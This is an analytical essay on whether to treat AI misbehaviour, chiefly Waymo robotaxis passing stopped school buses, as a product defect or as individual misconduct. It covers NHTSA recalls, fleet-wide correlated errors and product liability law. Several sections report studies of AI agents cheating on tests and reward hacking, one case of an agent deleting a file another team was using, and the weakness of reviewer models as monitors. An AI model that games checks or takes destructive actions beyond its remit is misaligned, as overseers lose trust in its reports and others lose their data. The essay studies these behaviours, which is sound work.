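# Treating AI misbehaviour as a product defect or as individual misconduct

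## Two ways to answer AI misbehaviour

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system breaks a rule or injures someone, public authorities can respond in two ways. They can treat the event as a fault in a product, which the company must repair wherever the product is in use (the defect frame). Or they can treat it as a wrongful act, to judge and penalise on its own facts as they would a person's (the misconduct frame). Authorities have long applied the defect frame to cars and the misconduct frame to drivers, and both frames apply to software that drives a car.

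On 22 September 2025 a driverless car run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a school bus that was letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the children, and drove off past the stop arm on the other side, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a file opened by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls in the United States. The car had no safety operator on board, and no one was injured.

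Under the defect frame, the authority deals with the manufacturer and investigates the whole fleet. NHTSA opened an investigation into an estimated 2,000 Waymo vehicles after a single media report of one event. It reasoned that earlier events of the same kind were likely because Waymo's software was covering about two million miles a week. To order a repair, NHTSA would have to establish a safety-related defect, which has its own legal tests, but not that anyone had been careless. In December Waymo declared a recall, a formal statement that a product has a safety defect, with a duty to repair it free of charge. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), lists the driving software as the recalled item on 3,067 vehicles and gives the share with the defect as 100%. The repair was a software update that Waymo had finished installing three weeks earlier.

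Under the misconduct frame, the same manoeuvre is a traffic offence committed at a particular place and time, and the driver is responsible for it. A prosecutor has to show that the vehicle passed the bus while its stop arm was out and that the accused was driving. In Georgia, the penalty can be a fine of up to $1,000 and possibly jail, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta*. Atlanta police mailed Waymo six notices of violation for passing the city's school buses, with $1,000 fines, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). But an officer who saw a driverless car break a traffic law could not write an ordinary citation, because the courts had no way to process one. Department policy was to write a report instead. Clint Crowe, a state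 representative who had co-sponsored Georgia's tougher school-bus law, observed that most traffic penalties are fines or licence suspensions, and that these cars have neither a driver nor a licence.

### How road law divided the work

The legal division between car and driver came decades after the car. Until the 1960s, American safety policy focused on roads and drivers and left vehicles to their manufacturers, according to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff 2021), a history for the Federal Highway Administration. Safety advocates often blamed "the nut behind the wheel". The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked that view in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and again before a Senate subcommittee in February 1966. He drew on research at the federal Bureau of Public Roads, which had found that most accidents involved average, responsible drivers working near the limits of their ability. If that is right,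 punishing them will not make them much better at driving. Nader wanted "remedial engineering rather than reprimand", starting with the car because it was the part of the problem "most under our control".

The U.S. Congress's *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* addressed both vehicle defects and driver misconduct. It provided for federal standards for vehicles and their equipment, and required manufacturers to notify buyers of any safety defect they discovered. It also expanded a national register of people whose driving licences the states had withdrawn. The Act's definition of a defect includes defects in "performance" as well as in construction, components and materials. That word matters now because bad driving by software is most clearly a matter of performance. Before 1974, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, manufacturers could choose whether to charge for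 repairs. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), Gerald Ford announced that he had signed amendments providing for the recall and remedy of defective vehicles at no cost to the owner.

The agency that Congress set up in 1966 became NHTSA at the end of 1970, and the division of labour between the federal government and the states has stayed much the same. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* lists vehicle standards, defects and recalls as federal responsibilities. The states license human drivers, write and enforce traffic law, and regulate insurance and liability. NHTSA expected these responsibilities to remain "largely unchanged" for automated driving. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Souweidane, 2026), a briefing for Congress, still lists keeping the status quo as an option, alongside changes to how NHTSA evaluates automated vehicles and what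 data companies must report.

The two columns fit driverless cars less well than NHTSA suggested. A rule such as "stay stopped while the arm is out" governs conduct when a person is driving, but for driving software it also specifies how equipment must perform. In the same guidance, the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, urged the states to leave the safety design and performance of automated driving to federal regulators alone. A state that enforces its school-bus law against Waymo is policing traffic and, in effect, also regulating a product to a small extent.

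### NHTSA's 2016 letter to Google

NHTSA had already faced a smaller version of this problem. In November 2015, Google (2015), whose self-driving project later became Waymo, asked the agency how a car with no steering wheel or pedals could meet federal standards that assumed a human driver. The regulations defined the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and Google's design had no such occupant. The company suggested that NHTSA could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for such a car, read it as the self-driving system, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position whether or not the person in it could control anything.

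NHTSA (2016) replied in February in a letter from its chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh. He wrote that, since no occupant could drive the car, the driver was better identified as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which was the self-driving system. In a footnote, he also classed the system as an item of motor vehicle equipment, so for these federal purposes the software was both the driver and a car part. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation significant but said manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met federal safety standards (IndustryWeek, *Google Car Could Be Its Own Driver*).

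Foxx's second remark describes the letter more accurately. Naming the software as driver settled who had to be able to operate the controls and receive the warning signals, but it did not make Google's car compliant. The brake standard requires a foot control, and NHTSA noted that the self-driving system has neither feet nor hands, so Google would need a new rule or an exemption. NHTSA agreed that the view behind the car could go to the software instead of a person. But it had no test for whether sensor data informs the software as well as mirrors inform a human, and without one it would not interpret the car as meeting the rear visibility standard. Its answers applied only to the design Google had described, and it kept the right to change or revoke them.

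The letter interpreted federal equipment standards and did not change state traffic law, licensing or liability. It is therefore weak authority for claiming either that software can commit a traffic offence or that its maker cannot. States have had to settle those questions themselves. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that Arizona law treats the automated driving system as the driver for purposes of traffic compliance, while Georgia law permits such a system to operate without a human driver but does not identify anyone as the driver instead. In September 2026, DeGeurin (2026) still described driverless cars and human drivers as living in "two different legal realities" in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*.

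### What a learned policy is

A mistake in conventional software usually has a specific location, like a crack in an axle. If a programmer writes an instruction for a car to wait for a school bus's stop arm but forgets the case where the car approaches from a side street, a colleague can find the gap by reading the program. Much of a modern AI system has no such written instructions to check.

A policy, in the engineers' sense, is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation, and a learned policy is one that a system acquires by training. Developers begin with a very large set of adjustable numbers. They run the system on recorded or simulated situations, score the result, shift the numbers slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeat this a great many times. One can write the outcome as

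a = π(s; θ)

where s is the situation as the sensors register it, a is the action, θ is the whole set of numbers and π is the procedure that combines them with the situation. No single number in θ stands for "school bus". The response to a stop arm depends on many of them together, and the same numbers affect the response to cyclists and delivery vans, so an adjustment that cures one fault can cause another. Tools for inspecting the numbers directly exist but give partial answers. Mostly, engineers find faults from outside, by putting the system through many situations and watching where it goes wrong.

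Waymo's recall report describes a fault that would be hard to find by reading the software. The software already had a feature meant to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo, the trouble at school buses began only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated, while the car was waiting for a school bus, that the car was in the way, and moved it on to clear the path. An inspector who read either the feature or the new prediction method alone might well have passed it, since each had a sensible purpose. Waymo says its technology learns from simulations of difficult scenarios and from driving logs, but it did not state how much of this process was learned and how much its programmers wrote by hand, so the case proves nothing about training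 itself.

NHTSA's questions to Waymo suit a fault of this kind. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for every similar incident over three years, with the software version in use each time. It also asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after, renderings of the car's planned path beside the predicted paths of other road users, and an explanation of the decision-making behind each event. Failure to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million. The defect approach therefore has penalties too, but they are for withholding information rather than for passing the bus.

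The equation also shows why a regulator might care about one event in one city. Each human driver has, in effect, a separate θ. The school district in Austin, Texas, records a little over 7,000 illegal passes of its buses a year, according to School Transportation News, the great majority by human drivers. Correcting one of those drivers doesn't change how the others drive. Copies of an AI system (a copy is one running instance, such as one car or one chat session) share the same θ if they run the same version, so two copies in the same situation will tend to do the same thing. A correlated error is one that many copies make in the same kind of situation because they share a policy. A change to that policy affects all of them, whether it makes their behaviour better or worse.

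### Whom to address, and what for

An authority responding to the Atlanta event could direct its action at the copy running in one car, the trained system or the company. The copy is the right target when the problem is limited to that car, such as a failing sensor, and NHTSA did ask Waymo whether any of the cars had been operating in a degraded state. If the trained policy is at fault, taking one car off the road achieves almost nothing.

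The trained system is what needs repair, and under Arizona law it is also the driver. But it has no money or licence to lose, so an authority can act on it only through a company. The developer, which trains the system and can change its policy, may be a different company from the operator, which runs it for the public. Atlanta is an easy case in this respect because Waymo is both, and it owns every car in the recall. Drew Ashby, a Georgia injury lawyer, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Waymo is itself the driver and can receive a ticket like anyone else. He doubted, however, that $1,000 would matter to Waymo or that prosecutors would want to take on such a complex case.

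Sometimes a person is also involved. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. One could blame human error, or a design that let a single wrong answer send the car past the bus. The investigation has not yet determined the cause.

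Who or what the response should target depends on its aim. To prevent a repeat, an authority has to get the trained system changed, because nothing else reaches every copy. Compensating an injured person requires someone who can pay, and courts already hear claims based on either individual misconduct or a product defect. A claimant who sues a driver generally has to prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care that caused the harm. According to a National Academies review of driverless-vehicle law, a claimant in the great majority of states can also sue the manufacturer over a defective product without proving fault. John Villasenor argued for Brookings in 2014 that product liability law would cope with driverless cars, and would give their makers strong reasons to build them safely, without broad new liability statutes.

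Expressing blame is a separate aim, and it requires someone whom blame can affect, which for now means a company or the people in it. The Georgia legislators who reacted to the video of the September event wanted to express blame at least as much as they wanted a repair. Crowe thought $1,000 was too little for a manufacturer whose cars break the law. Rick Williams, a state senator, wanted driverless cars to stop operating until someone had sorted the matter out. Even a software update that works perfectly does not satisfy a demand for blame, and a fine changes the policy only if it leads the company to change it.

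An official, legislator or company safety lead who receives a report of misbehaviour makes decisions in a rough order. They first have to find out whether other copies would do the same thing, because an error shared across copies calls for a different response from a single broken car. Then they choose a standard for judging whether the behaviour amounts to a defect, whether it amounts to misconduct, and who is responsible. Next they decide on penalties, repairs and, where someone has been hurt, compensation. After that, somebody has to check whether the behaviour has stopped. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA reached this stage with Waymo in November 2026, when it opened a query into whether the recall update had fixed the fault.

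## Finding out whether every copy shares the error

A report of misbehaviour usually describes what one copy did on one occasion. The official who receives it needs to know what other copies would do in the same situation, and how often. For software, engineers can settle much of this by experiment. If someone kept the right data, a developer can put a driving system through roughly the same encounter with a school bus a thousand times, each time with no memory of the earlier attempts, which is impossible with a human driver.

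### From one report to a failure rate

The first step is to preserve the record. For a car, that means the sensor data, the software version, the map, the planned path and any messages to remote staff. NHTSA's information request to Waymo covered much of this. For a chatbot or an agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating other software), it means the operator's instructions, the whole conversation, the tools' outputs and any stored memory. Companies overwrite logs and retire old versions, so the request to preserve them has to go out early.

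Engineers then replay the recorded situation on the same version, many times if the system has any randomness. If the copy fails in 95 replays out of 100, the fault lies in how the system responds to that situation. If it fails in one out of 100, the fault is still common to all copies, because each has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of failing. A failure that never recurs suggests that the record is missing something or that the fault was in that one machine. Replays of driving become less reliable once the simulated car does something the real car did not, because the recorded traffic no longer fits and the simulator has to estimate how other road users would have reacted.

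Next, engineers vary the situation one small change at a time. For the Atlanta school bus, they might change the angle of approach, the distance, the light, or whether a child is visible. The weakness is broad if the failure persists through most of these changes, but if moving the bus half a metre prevents it, the weakness is narrow and most of the fleet may never encounter it.

Running the same situation on other copies shows whether the fault is in the software or in one machine. Running it on earlier and later versions shows when the fault first appeared. Waymo's statement that its school-bus trouble began with the release of 20 August 2025 is an example of the kind of result this gives. Comparing versions can take many runs. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), described models taking forbidden shortcuts in its tests.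 According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 14.1% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Even if the runs were independent, chance could move each rate by about three percentage points in either direction, so the figures don't establish that any of the three versions was less prone to cheating than another.

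The last step is to estimate a failure rate per encounter, which is the number of failures divided by the number of times copies met the situation. Twenty illegal passes of school buses would be alarming if the fleet had met 50 stopped buses, and much less so if it had met 50,000. The failure count can also be too low. When NIST, the US standards agency, searched stored logs for cheating by AI agents, people confirmed each case that its software flagged, but the agency warned that the software might have missed others. It is therefore safest to treat a rate from old logs as a minimum. The rate also helps determine how many failure-free trials are needed to show that a repair worked.

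### How correlation changes the number of failures

Suppose that N copies each meet a situation once on a given day, and that each fails with probability p. The expected number of failures is Np, whether or not the copies have anything in common. What changes is the spread around that number, which depends on the correlation r between two copies. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on combining AI agents for reliability, gives the usual definition for yes-or-no failures:

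r = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

If the copies fail independently, r is 0. If they always fail together, r is 1. The variance of the total is the sum of each copy's own variance, p(1 − p), and a covariance of rp(1 − p) for every ordered pair of copies. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, so

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

If N = 3,000, close to the number of vehicles in Waymo's school-bus recall, and p = 0.01, the mean is 30 failures a day. With r = 0, the variance is 29.7 and the standard deviation is about 5, so on nearly every day there are between 20 and 40 failures. With r = 0.1, the term in square brackets is about 301 and the standard deviation rises to about 95. Such a small correlation has this effect because 3,000 copies form almost nine million ordered pairs.

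Replay tests give a way to estimate r. Let p(s) be the chance that a copy fails in situation s. Suppose that all copies meet the same situation on a given day and that any remaining randomness is independent between them. Then r equals the variance of p(s) across situations, divided by p(1 − p). If a system always responds to a given situation in the same way, p(s) is always 0 or 1, so r is 1. If failures are purely random and equally likely in every situation, r is 0.

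A regulator will want to know the chance that a second copy fails in a situation where one already has, which is p + r(1 − p). In the example it is about 11%, compared with 1% before anyone knew of the first failure, so a single failure can justify examining the whole fleet. But a day without failures is much less reassuring than the size of the fleet suggests, because 3,000 copies with r = 0.1 provide only about as much information about p as ten independent ones.

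Insurers depend even more on failures being independent. Without correlation, the standard deviation of a year's claims is 18% of the mean for 3,000 cars and about 6% for 30,000, so claims are easier to predict for a bigger fleet. With r = 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about three times the mean whatever the fleet's size. An insurer then has to hold more capital, cap what it pays for any single cause, or spread its business over developers whose systems don't tend to fail together.

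Even r does not fix how bad the worst day is. Here are two fleets with the same p of 0.01 and the same r of 0.1:

- The software has a weakness that comes into play on about 9% of days, and on those days each car has an 11% chance of failing. The fleet has about 330 failures on a bad day and none otherwise.
- On 90% of days the cars fail independently, about 30 at a time. On the rest they all do the same thing, which is nearly always right, but on one day in a thousand all 3,000 fail.

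An insurer that could survive scattered failures might be ruined if every copy failed at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all of them fail together. It also tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The measured figure rests on 17 problems, with a margin of error from 3.0% to 8.1%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A common failure should be easier to produce among copies of one model than among the different models tested here.

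### Why copies still differ

In the equation a = π(s; θ), copies of one version share the trained numbers, θ, but each copy has its own input, s. Some systems also add a random draw. A language model, for example, computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Two copies with identical input can therefore produce different first words and end up taking different actions.

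Whether a copy misbehaves can depend far more on context than on sampling. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions, and some cheated by submitting work that passed an automated check without doing the task. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

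Context can make copies behave differently, but it can also make them fail together, which complicates the diagnosis. A hundred agents cheating in the same way doesn't prove a common flaw in training, because they may all have read the same bad example. Replaying one of them with an empty record would help to distinguish these causes. Both were present in Vaid's experiments, since a third of the agents cheated with no example to copy.

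User and operator instructions are another source of difference. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis 2026), the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5% overall but rose in four models. The 1,518 runs included only one for each combination of model, task and instructions, so each of those four increases compares just 23 runs with 23 others, and some may be noise. The overall fall is much more reliable, and it means two companies renting the same model can have quite different rates of misbehaviour if their instructions differ.

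Stored memory works like context that persists across sessions, so an agent that keeps notes may diverge enough from the other copies that an authority would consider treating it as a separate offender. Local settings, such as a city's map or the permissions an operator grants, differ between sites. Hardware also differs. One car may have a misaligned camera, and different processors can round numbers slightly differently. A fleet in the middle of an update runs two versions at once.

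The pattern of failures gives a first indication of which cause is at work.

| What the tests or records show | Most likely cause | Who else is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The failure recurs on other copies of the same version | The learned policy, or other software common to the version | Every copy that meets the situation |
| It starts with one release and is absent from the one before | A change in that release | Every copy running it |
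| It follows one car or machine and stops when a part is replaced | Hardware | That unit, or others with the same part |
| It occurs only under one operator's instructions or settings | Configuration | That operator's copies |
| It needs a particular conversation, shared record or memory | Context acting on the policy | Any copy with a similar history |
| Many copies fail at one address | The map, the street or local enforcement | Any copy sent there |

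Hardware and configuration faults are the clearest cases of a local cause. Errors triggered by context or location are harder to classify, because the trigger is local but every copy may respond to it in the same way.

### Two cities' parking tickets

Parking tickets in Austin show how easily people can conclude more from a pattern than the evidence supports. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* summarises city records that The Wall Street Journal obtained. The records list 83 citations to Waymo vehicles since the service arrived in 2024, with fines of $9,325. Tow-away zones accounted for 64 citations, unpaid meters for 13 and double parking for nine. These add up to 86, so some tickets may fall into more than one category. Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, concluded that the cluster showed a system-level bug, with cars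 across the fleet repeating one mistake.

That may well be right. A single broken car would be an odd explanation for 64 similar tickets, and the same software was choosing where to stop. But the published counts leave out how many different cars were ticketed, which software versions they were running, and how often Waymo's cars stopped near tow-away zones without getting a ticket. Parking officers may also patrol those zones more. The category combines cars that fail to recognise a tow-away zone with cars that recognise it and stop anyway to collect a passenger, and those two faults need different repairs. The records are enough to justify a replay at the ticketed addresses, but not to calculate a failure rate.

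San Francisco's larger numbers can be broken down by location. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) counted tickets since January 2025. 凤凰网's *Waymo无人车18个月在旧金山吃了8300多张违停罚单 同一个路口被贴577次条* (2026), a Chinese news report, breaks down those figures, placing 577 tickets at 85 North Point Street near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at 150 Beach Street and 288 on one stretch of Drumm Street. It treats the repetition as a failure of the algorithm to learn. Ottenheimer (2026), in a hostile blog post titled *Waymo Fines Really Just Billionaires Buying City Streets for Waymo Elites*, rejects this fleet-wide explanation for North Point Street. Ottenheimer calculates that 577 tickets is about one a day, and suggests that a single parking officer was walking the same block each morning and finding a Waymo car in the same queue.

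Ottenheimer had no patrol records to support this objection, but it is a good one, because a daily patrol could inflate the count at one address without any change in how the cars behave. It can't account for much, though, since the three addresses together produced about 15% of the tickets, and 2,038 tickets across the city were for stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as buses. An investigator would want to know whether Waymo's cars make the same choice at bus stops that nobody patrols. If they do, the problem is in the policy, but if it is confined to a few kerbs, correcting the map might fix it.

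### Different models, similar mistakes

Besides checking copies of one system for correlated errors, an authority may need to know whether a competitor's product has the same fault. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker lists a cheating score for 20 models, which is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 software environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

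The scores run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Versions from the same developer also differ: Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. An investigation should therefore name the version as well as the company. These averages don't show how a model's cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that scores 62.8% could always cheat in some scenarios and never in others, or it could cheat about five times in eight in all of them. Repeated runs of each variant would distinguish the first case, a set of specific faults, from the second, a general tendency.

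Models with different failure rates can also fail on the same cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Some of the excess agreement must come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

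Newer work suggests the same. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how differently a set of models will fail.

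This affects the diagnosis directly, because investigators with millions of log entries will often use a second AI model to review the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models both accept a false statement. The rate depends on each model's error rate, p₁ and p₂, as well as on the correlation:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

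Researchers tested 15 models on five datasets, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of cases where both models were wrong only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the models, that share rose slightly. A reviewer model from another company is therefore a weak safeguard unless it is also accurate on the kind of case being reviewed.

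Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same system or on systems with common parts. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) modelled two firms hiring with a shared algorithm and showed that their decisions can be worse overall even when the algorithm is more accurate on each case than the firms' separate methods. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tested whether common components lead to the same people getting bad outcomes everywhere. Sharing training data reliably had that effect. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that companies adapt for their own uses, gave mixed results that depended on how the model was adapted. If a fault turns up in one product built on such a model, the others need their own tests.

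Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. With 20 firms each interviewing the top quarter of applicants, independent random choices would leave about 0.3% of applicants without an interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for every job. In a fuller simulation, where applicants could choose between offers, those who found work did better on average when all firms used one model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt even on the claim that monoculture raises the risk of systematic exclusion. So although an error shared by many systems is concentrated on the same people, who can't escape it by going to another firm, it isn't automatically worse for the public than a mix of different errors.

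### How far copies are the same driver

Waymo calls its software "the Waymo Driver", in the singular, and Mark Geistfeld, a liability scholar at New York University, has made a legal argument based on a similar idea. He pointed out that the whole fleet shares what each car learns. According to NYU Law's *Rules of the Road*, he argued in 2017 that a court could therefore judge the system on data from the whole fleet, and that a manufacturer might avoid liability if its cars proved at least twice as safe as conventional ones.

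The description is close to the truth for cars running the same version on the same hardware in the same situation. Those cars may behave more consistently than one person does from day to day, since people get tired and distracted. The description is also the right one for repair, but it works less well for a fleet's record over several years, which mixes many versions. An average across those versions can look excellent even when the current release has a new and dangerous fault around school buses.

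The claim is weaker for chatbots and agents. Copies of one model work under different instructions and with different histories, and the experiments by Vaid and Kouremetis show that these differences can change the rate of misbehaviour several-fold. The copies share a set of tendencies, but how often those show up depends on how each company has set up the model.

Even when every copy runs the same policy, an incident may have a cause that the other copies don't share. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Another copy given the correct answer might have stayed where it was. To find out, investigators would have to replay the approach twice, once with each answer.

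## Deciding whether a learned behaviour is a defect

Tests can show that a driving system passes stopped school buses, and how often. Whether that makes the system defective is a legal question. In the United States, NHTSA answers it under a federal statute when it seeks a recall, and courts answer it under state product liability law when an injured person sues the manufacturer. The same behaviour can count as a defect in a recall but not in a lawsuit.

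### The regulator's test

The statutory definition of a defect covers bad performance as well as bad parts, but leaves open what makes performance defective. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, supplied a working definition in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as the Wheels case. The case concerned pickup trucks that General Motors (GM) had built in the early 1960s with a three-piece wheel that sometimes broke. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks and argued that the wheel was defective only if it failed within the weight limits in the owner's manual. The trial court had held that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever the cause.

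The appeals court rejected both positions. It held that a component is defective if it is subject to "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as some overloading, but failures from ordinary ageing don't count. The government doesn't have to explain why the part fails. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that owners abused the product in ways it could not have foreseen, and the court sent the case back because GM might have been able to prove that.

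A "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial, given the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safe operation. The government had sworn statements about 436 broken wheels and projected that a fuller survey would have found 1,503. Even the projected number was less than 0.2% of the 810,000 wheels GM had fitted, but the court called this clear evidence of a significant number.

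NHTSA (2016) applied these principles to automated driving in an enforcement bulletin that September. Like the letter to Google, the bulletin treats driving software as equipment. It defines software to include data as well as code, which seems to cover a policy's trained parameters. NHTSA also takes the bolder position that a defect exists if engineers know the root cause of a software hazard, even if no vehicle has failed yet. The bulletin isn't binding, and NHTSA can revise it without notice, but most of its propositions come from court decisions.

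This test suits learned policies fairly well. An agency that can't find a fault in the trained parameters can rely on the record of what the cars did. The rule on foreseeable misuse should also apply, since a robotaxi company can foresee that buses will stop at odd angles and that other drivers will behave badly. What counts as a known root cause is less clear. Suppose a car passes the bus in 95 of 100 simulated replays, but nobody can explain why. Engineers know what triggers the failure but not its mechanism, and NHTSA's bulletin leaves open whether that is enough to find a defect without real-world failures.

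A recall also requires the defect to create an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury. The agency generally has to show that the defect will probably lead to a non-negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. For a hazard as serious as an engine fire, the D.C. Circuit has accepted an "exceedingly small" number. The court has also treated a defect as presumptively unreasonable if it is systematic and prevalent in a class of vehicles. An error shared by every copy of a model comes close to meeting that description automatically.

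The D.C. Circuit read the word "unreasonable" as requiring a "commonsense" balance between safety and cost, and noted that manufacturers need not build parts that never fail. It also allowed a manufacturer to limit a defect finding to one distinct type of use, since a part might fail in police cars but not in family cars. A robotaxi company could try to limit a defect finding involving school buses to cars working near schools, but that would be hard to defend if the same cars work near schools for only part of the day.

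The test is harder to apply when people disagree about whether the product failed at all. In *United States v. General Motors* (D.C. Cir. 1988), about cars whose brakes allegedly locked, the court contrasted the government's circumstantial evidence with the broken parts in earlier cases. A video of a car passing a bus's stop arm is more like a broken part, because traffic law specifies what the car should have done. Sudden braking is more ambiguous, but excessive caution can also be a defect. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) reports that Tesla owners lodged 354 complaints of unexpected braking over nine months, and that NHTSA estimated the problem could affect up to 416,000 vehicles. Tesla also recalled a driver-assistance software update to stop false triggers of emergency braking.

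### The courts' tests

An injured person who sues must generally show that a defect caused the injury. *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (Marchant and Lindor, 2012) sets out the three kinds of defect in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, and the manufacturer is liable even if it took all possible care. In a driverless car, a misaligned camera or a corrupted software installation would qualify. Marchant and Lindor expected few such defects in these cars, because companies can copy software accurately.

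Whether a learned fault counts as a manufacturing defect depends on what we take the intended design to be. If it is the trained policy, a car that passes a stopped school bus is working as designed, and so is every other copy. If it is the developer's specification, which presumably includes stopping for school buses, the whole fleet departs from it. A claimant would much prefer the second reading, because it wouldn't matter how careful the company had been. But since no developer intends its cars to crash, that reading would also turn almost every serious driving error into a manufacturing defect, and I expect courts to resist it for that reason.

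A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence leaves the product not reasonably safe. Warnings are of little use to a child stepping off a bus, who has never bought or ridden in the car, but a warning from the developer to the company operating the car could matter. If a developer knows its driving policy handles school buses badly and licenses it to a separate operator without saying so, it has withheld information the operator could have used to avoid school routes.

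Most disputes about learned behaviour will concern design defects, for which courts use two tests. Under the first, the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than a reasonable consumer would expect. Walker Smith (2017) suggests that a consumer will expect an automated car to do at least as well as she would in any situation. This standard is demanding because a system can be much safer overall and still make mistakes that no attentive person would. Marchant and Lindor note that many states are moving away from this test and that courts consider it a poor fit for technical evidence.

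The more common test weighs risk against utility. The claimant generally has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. In economic terms, the design is defective if

B < n(p₀ − p₁)qL

Here n is the number of times the fleet meets the situation in a year, p₀ is the failure rate of the existing design, and p₁ is the failure rate of the safer alternative. q is the chance that a failure injures someone, and L is the average loss when it does. The right-hand side is the expected harm that the alternative would avoid each year. B is the added annual cost of the alternative, including any new harm it causes elsewhere. Juries rarely see figures for all of these, but lawyers on both sides will argue about their size.

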